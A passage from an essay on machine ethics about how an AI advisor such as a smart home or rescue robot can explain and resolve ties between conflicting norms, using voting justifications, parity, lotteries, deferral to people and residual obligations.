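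Trust and satisfaction are therefore poor measures of whether an explanation shows how a machine broke a tie. In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024), participants who could ask contrastive questions about a smart home's schedule were significantly more satisfied with it. But they did not rate their own understanding of how smart homes use AI significantly higher than the other participants did (5.80 on average, against 5.57).

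### Explaining the result of a vote

The usual explanation of a vote's result is the vote count. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainable Voting* that a record of the count lets voters check that officials applied the rule correctly, but is unlikely to convince them that the decision was good. Social choice theorists have therefore developed explanations that derive the result from principles, called axioms, that voters may already accept.

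Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, give an example that fits the smart home. Two stakeholders rank alerting the parents first, doing nothing second and alerting the police third. Another stakeholder has the opposite ranking. Under the Borda rule, alerting the parents gets four points, doing nothing three and alerting the police two. A program could justify this result in three steps:

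1. If only one of the two stakeholders who agree had voted, alerting the parents should win.
2. If only the other two stakeholders had voted, their opposite rankings should produce a three-way tie.
3. When the two groups vote together, the group with a clear winner should decide, so alerting the parents should win.

A stakeholder can accept or reject each step. The second step can be doubted, because doing nothing is in the middle of both rankings and could be a fair compromise. Cailloux and Endriss note that a program could also generate an argument for the middle option, which wins under the veto rule because nobody ranks it last. Voting can therefore also provide explanations for different outcomes, each based on different principles.

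Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extend this approach to any set of principles. A justification in their sense consists of the principles and a minimal set of their applications that forces the outcome. One of their examples justifies a tie. Suppose the user ranks alerting the parents first and alerting the police second, the law has these two the other way round, and both rank doing nothing last:

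1. Both stakeholders prefer alerting the parents to doing nothing, so doing nothing should not win.
2. The rule should treat the stakeholders alike and the actions alike, so alerting the parents and alerting the police should either both win or both lose.
3. At least one action must win, so both do.

Boixel and Endriss also prove that the same principles cannot justify two different outcomes for the same ballots. If they could, any voting rule that satisfied them would have to return both outcomes, but a rule returns only one, and a justification may use only principles that at least one rule satisfies. The result still holds if one of the outcomes relies on additional principles. So nobody can justify alerting only the parents while keeping all the principles that led to the tie. Someone who wants a single action has to give up one of those principles, for example by giving the user a casting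 vote.

These explanations can be short. Peters and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to justify a Borda result grows with the square of the number of options, and that no method based on the same principles can do fundamentally better. The number of voters hardly affects the length. They explain an election with eight voters and four options in three short stages, and their explanation for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer. Finding a justification can take a lot of computation, but *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) presents an algorithm fast enough for decisions of practical interest.

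### Does easy explanation make up for ties?

Argumentation can explain why each stakeholder wants a particular action, while voting cannot. A ballot shows that the law prefers calling the police, but not that the reason is that the smoking is illegal. When the graph has only one extension, the same reasons also explain the machine's choice. As Liao and colleagues argue, these explanations could well justify accepting an occasional tie across all of an advisor's decisions.

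But the advantage is smallest in a tie. The graph then explains both actions equally well, and a ranking, a default or a coin toss decides between them. A voting procedure can explain that selection just as easily. Justifications based on axioms can also show that the options are tied and identify which principles one would have to give up to get a single winner.

An argumentation program could use this idea. When a graph contains only two arguments and they attack each other, the program can show that swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so the attacks give no reason to prefer either. The marijuana graph is not symmetric between the two sides, but the program can still report that both positions are preferred extensions.

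If the house then alerts the parents because its owner ranked family responsibility above legality, it should tell the teenager that alerting the police was equally justified, that the owner's ranking decided between the two actions, and that the opposite ranking would have led it to call the police. The teenager would then know to raise the ranking with the owner rather than dispute the house's reasoning.

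## Acting when the tie remains

The house could explain its choice to the teenager because its owner had ranked the values. If the owner has no ranking and every other method has left the two actions tied, the house still has to act. Its reasonable options depend on why the actions are tied, but the graph shows the same two arguments attacking each other whether the actions are equally good, cannot be compared, or differ in a way nobody has discovered.

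### Equal, incomparable or unknown

Sending either of two identical ambulances from the same station is equally good. Alerting the parents and alerting the police may be incomparable, which means that neither is better but they are not equally good. Or one may be better, but the stakeholders may not know enough to tell which.

Slightly improving one of two options can show that they were not equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates this with someone who thinks that a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than one as a philosopher. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career. If the two careers had been equally good, the legal career would now be better than the philosophical one. Many people would still be unable to say that it is, so for them the careers were not equal.

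In general, let A and B be two options and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

For the house, A could be alerting the parents, B alerting the police, and A+ alerting the parents with a more tactful message. A and B were equal if the stakeholders agree that the more tactful message settles the matter, but not if they welcome the better message and remain as divided as before.

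The improvement has to be relevant to the comparison. Suppose a robot can rescue only one of two people, and could also save the first person's umbrella if it rescues that person. Few people would choose the first person because of the umbrella, but this does not show that the two claims to rescue are unequal. The umbrella does not strengthen anyone's claim to rescue, so step 2 fails.

An advisor that scores actions with numbers treats every tie as equality, so the smallest addition to either score breaks the tie. A well-worded message would therefore be enough to make it alert the parents, even if the stakeholders thought the wording far too minor to decide whether to call the police.

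One objection to the test is that one career may have been better all along, by a margin too large for $1,000 to make up. Chang replies that this is implausible for some comparisons. Someone may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be odd to insist that one of the original drinks does taste better to this person, who just cannot know which.

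She also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular case. It assumes that a single dollar can never turn a career from worse to better than a very different one. If we raise the lawyer's salary dollar by dollar, from clearly too low to clearly high enough, the legal career must at some salary be neither better nor worse than the other. If the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents less would make the legal career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would make the difference, which contradicts the assumption.

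Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the same test to the strength of moral requirements in *Moral Dilemmas* (1988), and Christopher Gowans raised the objection from ignorance against him. The objection is harder to answer for moral requirements than for matters of taste, because nobody can settle what morality requires by trying each option. A moral advisor can use the test to show that two actions are not equal, but not to tell whether they are incomparable or the stakeholders lack relevant knowledge.

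### On a par

Most philosophers assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or as good as the other. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. A series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, runs from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. If one small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

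This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, even though repeated removals eventually leave a single grain. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's defence against this comparison overlooks one way her argument could commit the same fallacy, and that this would also explain why its main premise seems so plausible. Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, worries that the premise about small changes begs the question, because it leaves very little room for incomparability from the start. These difficulties are serious because Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes her argument as one by elimination, which fails if it doesn't rule out every alternative.

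Chang herself accepts an exception that matters for stakeholders, in which a small change does make incomparable actions comparable. Suppose that one action gives the user a welfare of 10 and the teenager 9, while another gives the user 9 and the teenager 10. If one person's welfare cannot be traded against another's, the only available rule is that an outcome is better when someone gains and nobody loses. The two actions are incomparable under this rule, but raising the user's welfare from 9 to 10 under the second action makes it better than the first.

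This suggests a second test that uses a large improvement instead of a small one. If the first action gave the user 1,000 instead of 10, it would still be incomparable with the second, because the teenager would still be worse off under it. Stakeholders who think a large enough benefit to one person would decide the choice are willing to make trade-offs, and may be able to negotiate a better option. Those who reject all such trade-offs need an option that leaves nobody worse off.

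Parity matters to Chang because she thinks one can justify a choice only between comparable options. She leaves open how to justify a choice between options on a par. Establishing that two actions are on a par therefore does not determine which one a machine should take.

### Picking

In *Picking and Choosing*, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977) distinguish choosing, which is based on reasons, from picking, which people do when they are indifferent. A shopper who wants a can of Campbell's soup and faces a row of them picks one.

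Picking is the natural response when two actions are equally good. It can also be reasonable when information is missing and nobody can get more. If someone must leave through one of two closed doors and has no evidence about which one leads to safety, they can only pick, even if a lot depends on the outcome.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning thinks that one may also pick between incomparable options. That seems right for a single decision, but a series of picks can go wrong. Suppose the house can alert the parents with a tactful message or alert the police. It picks the police and starts to prepare a report. Five minutes later, when there is only time to send the parents a blunt message, it reconsiders and picks the parents. Each pick was permissible, but the parents receive a blunt message when the house could have sent a tactful one.

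This cannot happen if the options are equal. If calling the police is exactly as good as the tactful message, it is better than the blunt one, so the house has a reason not to switch. A machine that chooses between incomparable actions should therefore keep to its first choice unless it learns something new.

A program needs an instruction for breaking ties, since it can't pick on a whim as people do. Often it will take the first item on a list, and if the list is alphabetical, the house follows a fixed order that nobody decided on. Henning considers a similar pattern in people. He imagines learning that, on 99 out of 100 occasions when he could rescue only one of two people, he picked the one with the brighter shirt. He sees nothing wrong with this, since the shirt triggers his pick but is not his reason for it. A tendency to pick people of one sex or race would be different, because it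 probably comes from attitudes that are objectionable in themselves. By this standard, a designer may leave a harmless pattern alone, but first has to check for patterns, including accidental ones caused by the order of a list.

### Drawing lots

A lottery differs from picking in that it deliberately gives each option a known chance. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires this. His theory, as Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains it, starts from the principle that one should treat equal claims equally. Suppose a robot can rescue either Ann or Ben from a burning building, but not both, and their claims are equally strong:

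| What the robot does | Ann's and Ben's chances beforehand | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues Ann without a draw | 1 and 0 | Only Ann lives |
| Tosses a fair coin | ½ and ½ | Only one of them lives |
| Rescues nobody | 0 and 0 | Both die |

Tossing a coin gives Ann and Ben an equal chance of rescue, but the robot still saves only one of them, as it would have without the toss. On Broome's theory, the toss is therefore only second best in fairness. Rescuing nobody would be perfectly fair, but saving a life matters more than the gain in fairness.

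Other benefits can outweigh fairness too. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing it. A lottery is thus a response to equal claims rather than to hard decisions in general.

For Broome, a chance of rescue matters even to someone who is not rescued because it is a "surrogate satisfaction" of that person's claim. Saunders takes a similar view in *The Equality of Lotteries* when discussing the lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, which caused a public outcry. On this view, each child's equal chance stands in for an equal claim to the place.

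Henning doubts that a chance is a benefit at all. Suppose Ben learns that the robot will either toss a coin or rescue the person whose name someone wrote down earlier, and he thinks the name is equally likely to be his or Ann's. His prospects of survival are the same either way, so he has no reason to pay for the coin toss. Counting the chance as a further benefit, on top of those prospects, would count it twice. Once Ben has lost the toss, the chance he had is worth nothing to him, so if the authorities offered to declare the toss invalid and hold a new draw, he would accept even if his new chance were tiny.

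Peter Stone defends lotteries differently, because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones it excludes. Stone (2009) adds in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* that fairness of treatment shows only in the allocator's intentions, not in the final allocation. If the robot rescues Ann, nobody can tell from the result whether it tossed a coin or favoured her. A machine that draws lots should therefore keep a record that others can check, or an operator could repeat the draw until the preferred person wins.

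Henning replies that other methods exclude bad reasons just as well. The robot could draw a random date and rescue the person whose birthday comes next. If Ann's birthday is a week before Ben's, her chances are far better than his, yet no prejudice can affect the result. He also points out that prejudice may affect the decision earlier, because someone who undervalues Ben's claim will never regard it as equal to Ann's and so will never hold the lottery. The same applies to an argumentation graph, where the robot holds a lottery only if the designer's table of contraries and the stakeholders' norms produce a tie.

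I find Henning's objections to surrogate satisfaction convincing, but a designer has another reason to have the robot draw lots. The robot's owner may have written the list it would otherwise pick from, and drawing lots prevents the owner from using that list to favour anyone.

The case for a lottery is also weaker when the tie is between norms. Ann and Ben have claims to the same good, whereas the law that supports calling the police is not a person whose life is at stake. Tossing a coin to choose between the parents and the police may stop a stakeholder from steering the result, but it does not divide a good fairly between two claimants. If the tie exists only because information is missing, a lottery may end the search for a fact that would have broken the tie.

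New claimants can also appear after a draw. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* discusses a case in which sailor B wins a draw for the only buoy, but two more sailors fall into the water before anyone throws it. On one reading of Broome, fairness now requires a new draw among B and the two newcomers. If the first draw was between B and one other sailor, B's overall chance of getting the buoy would be one in six, while each newcomer's would be one in three. A machine that draws lots therefore needs a rule for when a result becomes final.

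### A hundred identical cases

Designers write a tie-breaking method for many houses at once. Suppose a hundred households own the same system, and each system detects a teenager smoking marijuana and finds the same tie between calling the police and not calling them. The designer could program each system to toss its own coin, choose one action for all of them, or toss a single coin in advance and apply the result everywhere.

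| Method | Each teenager's chance of a police call | Number of police calls | Pairs of households treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw in each house | ½ | Usually 40 to 60 | 2,475 of 4,950 on average |
| A fixed rule that the designer chooses | 0 or 1 | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| One draw for all the houses | ½ | 0 or 100 | 0 |

With a separate random draw for each teenager, the number of calls to the police falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. About half the teenagers therefore face the police, although they all did the same thing. If a teenager complains that the police came to her house but not to her neighbour's, the true answer is that both had the same chance, which is an odd explanation from a system that is supposed to act on reasons.

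A fixed rule treats all the households alike, and they can know in advance what to expect. However, it gives one side of the dispute everything and lets the designer decide which side. The single draw avoids this by giving every teenager the same chance beforehand and the same treatment afterwards. The risk is that calling the police turns out to be a terrible mistake and the system makes it a hundred times. Fresh draws would spread that risk and might also reveal the mistake, since the designer could compare the two groups of households.

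The comparison changes if each of the hundred cases is a rescue with two people in danger. Every method then saves a hundred people and loses a hundred, so no method can give everyone the same outcome. A fixed rule determines who dies. A rule to save the person on the left is harmless if people stand on either side by accident, but under a rule to save the younger person, the older one always dies. Fresh draws seem better here, because the people with competing claims are in the same building, and giving each of them a chance does not create a difference between cases that would otherwise have had the same outcome.

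A fixed rule or a single draw works well when the same tie between norms recurs in many households. If people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, a fresh draw each time is more suitable.

### Finding out more

If the tie comes from missing information, it is usually best to look for that information. Prakken recommends this for conflicts between beliefs but does not discuss how long to investigate.

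Suppose a child is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a robot has time to search only one. Searching the right room is worth 10 and searching the wrong one is worth 0, so picking a room is worth 5 on average. A heat scan would show where the child is, but the delay would reduce the value of finding the child by *c*. Scanning first is then worth 10 − *c*, so the robot should scan if *c* is less than 5.

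If the robot has instead established that there is a child in each room, with equal claims and equal chances of survival, a scan won't help it choose and will only delay the rescue. The same holds for incomparable actions once all the facts are known. But a machine may be unable to tell which kind of tie it faces. Someone who believes that every hard comparison has a hidden answer could always ask for one more fact, so the machine needs a deadline as well as an estimate of how much the next fact would help.

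Gathering more information can also be morally objectionable. A smart home could learn more about a teenager's smoking by reading his messages or listening at his door, but the user's privacy norm would attack those actions too. The house should therefore add the argument for investigating to the graph with the others.

### Handing over the decision

Asking a person makes sense when that person knows something the machine does not, such as whether the teenager has a prescription. It also makes sense when the options are incomparable or on a par, since a parent or a doctor can take responsibility for a decision that the reasons don't settle. It achieves little when the options are equal, as with two identical ambulances, because the person can only pick one, which the machine could have done sooner.

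Choosing whom to ask may settle the dispute, because if the house asks the parents or a police officer which of the two to alert, it has already alerted the one it asks. Asking a stakeholder also effectively gives that stakeholder the deciding vote. A neutral person would avoid this, but someone has to appoint one before the tie arises, and a household may not want a stranger to hear about its teenager.

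People may also act on the bad reasons that Stone wants lotteries to exclude. An operator choosing between Ann and Ben may prefer the one who looks more like a relative. So there is a case for keeping people out of the final selection between equal claims to rescue, but not out of the earlier decision about whether the claims are equal.

Finally, the person may not answer, so the designer has to choose one of the other responses for the machine to use while it waits and after the deadline.

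### Doing nothing

A machine that does nothing while it waits still affects the outcome. In the marijuana case, the police receive no report, which is what the manufacturer wanted. In the burning building, both Ann and Ben die. Delay can also remove an option, for example if the house deletes its recordings after a day and the police would need them as evidence.

People nevertheless sometimes prefer that nobody receive a benefit. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory, fairness gives their preference some support, since staying at home treats them equally. Whether equal treatment is worth the loss depends on the size of the benefit, so reasoning that is acceptable for a family outing should not be applied to a rescue.

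Waiting makes the most sense when information is missing, more is coming, and the delay will do little harm. When the options are equally good, waiting only postpones the benefit. When they are incomparable, waiting is a third action that needs its own argument in the graph, and a designer who makes it the default exempts it from challenge.

### What the machine's owner still owes

Whatever the house does, it leaves one obligation unmet. Bernard Williams's essay *Ethical consistency* (1965) compares moral conflicts like this one with conflicts of beliefs and of desires. If one of two conflicting beliefs proves false, nothing is left of it to regret. If a person satisfies one of two conflicting desires, the other may persist as regret for what the person missed. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desires in this respect, since an obligation can persist even after someone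 rightly sets it aside.

Williams therefore rejected the rule that two duties combine into a duty to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen would keep the rule for duties that the agent can fulfil together. On both views, each duty in a conflict remains a separate duty, and fulfilling one does not cancel the other.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. This is a good objection for ordinary conflicts. If a doctor breaks a lunch appointment to save a patient, the patient's need outweighs the promise, and one could say that the promise then requires only politeness. In a tie, however, neither reason outweighs the other. Sinnott-Armstrong defines a moral dilemma as a conflict between moral requirements in which neither overrides the other, so the objection does not apply to his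 cases.

The clearest of these cases are symmetrical. Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), imagines a rescuer who can save only one of two identical twins. Both obligations come from the same principle, to save lives. Marcus denies that this makes the principle inconsistent, because one could obey it fully in some possible circumstances. The rescuer faced unlucky circumstances, and still has reason to feel guilt about the twin who died.

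Someone who accepts Brink's disjunctive account will disagree. On that view the rescuer had one duty, to save one twin or the other, and fulfilled it, so the rescuer has no wrong to apologise for, although it would be callous not to express sorrow to the family. I think this account fits the twins better than it fits a broken promise. If a care robot has promised to visit two patients at the same time and can keep only one promise, the patient it doesn't visit still has grounds for complaint, even though the robot kept its promise to the other.

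Whether someone owes compensation depends less on this dispute, because people can owe it without having done wrong. Hal may have been right to take Carla's insulin to save his life, but he should still replace it. Similarly, even if the house was justified in calling the police, a teenager who needs a lawyer as a result should not necessarily bear the whole cost of a decision that could equally well have gone the other way.

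A machine cannot pay for a lawyer, and an apology it generates automatically is worth little unless a person takes responsibility for it. The duty to make amends therefore falls on the owner who installed the system, the manufacturer who sold it, or whoever chose the tie-breaking method. They can make amends only if they know what happened, so the machine should record which obligation it left unmet and whom this affected. Stakeholders could agree in advance who pays, for example through a fund to which the manufacturer contributes.

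If a robot can later make up for neglecting one obligation but not the other, it has a reason to fulfil the other now. For example, it can visit the disappointed patient an hour later, but nobody can make up for a death. The designer should check whether the graph includes this reason before treating the actions as tied. It doesn't break the tie for Ann and Ben, or for the twins, because either loss would be equally irreparable.

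Marcus argues that dilemmas also give us a duty to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise. A hospital that schedules one robot for two patients at the same hour should change its timetable as well as apologise. If a family's smart home has had to choose between calling the parents and calling the police, the family can decide together which it should call next time.
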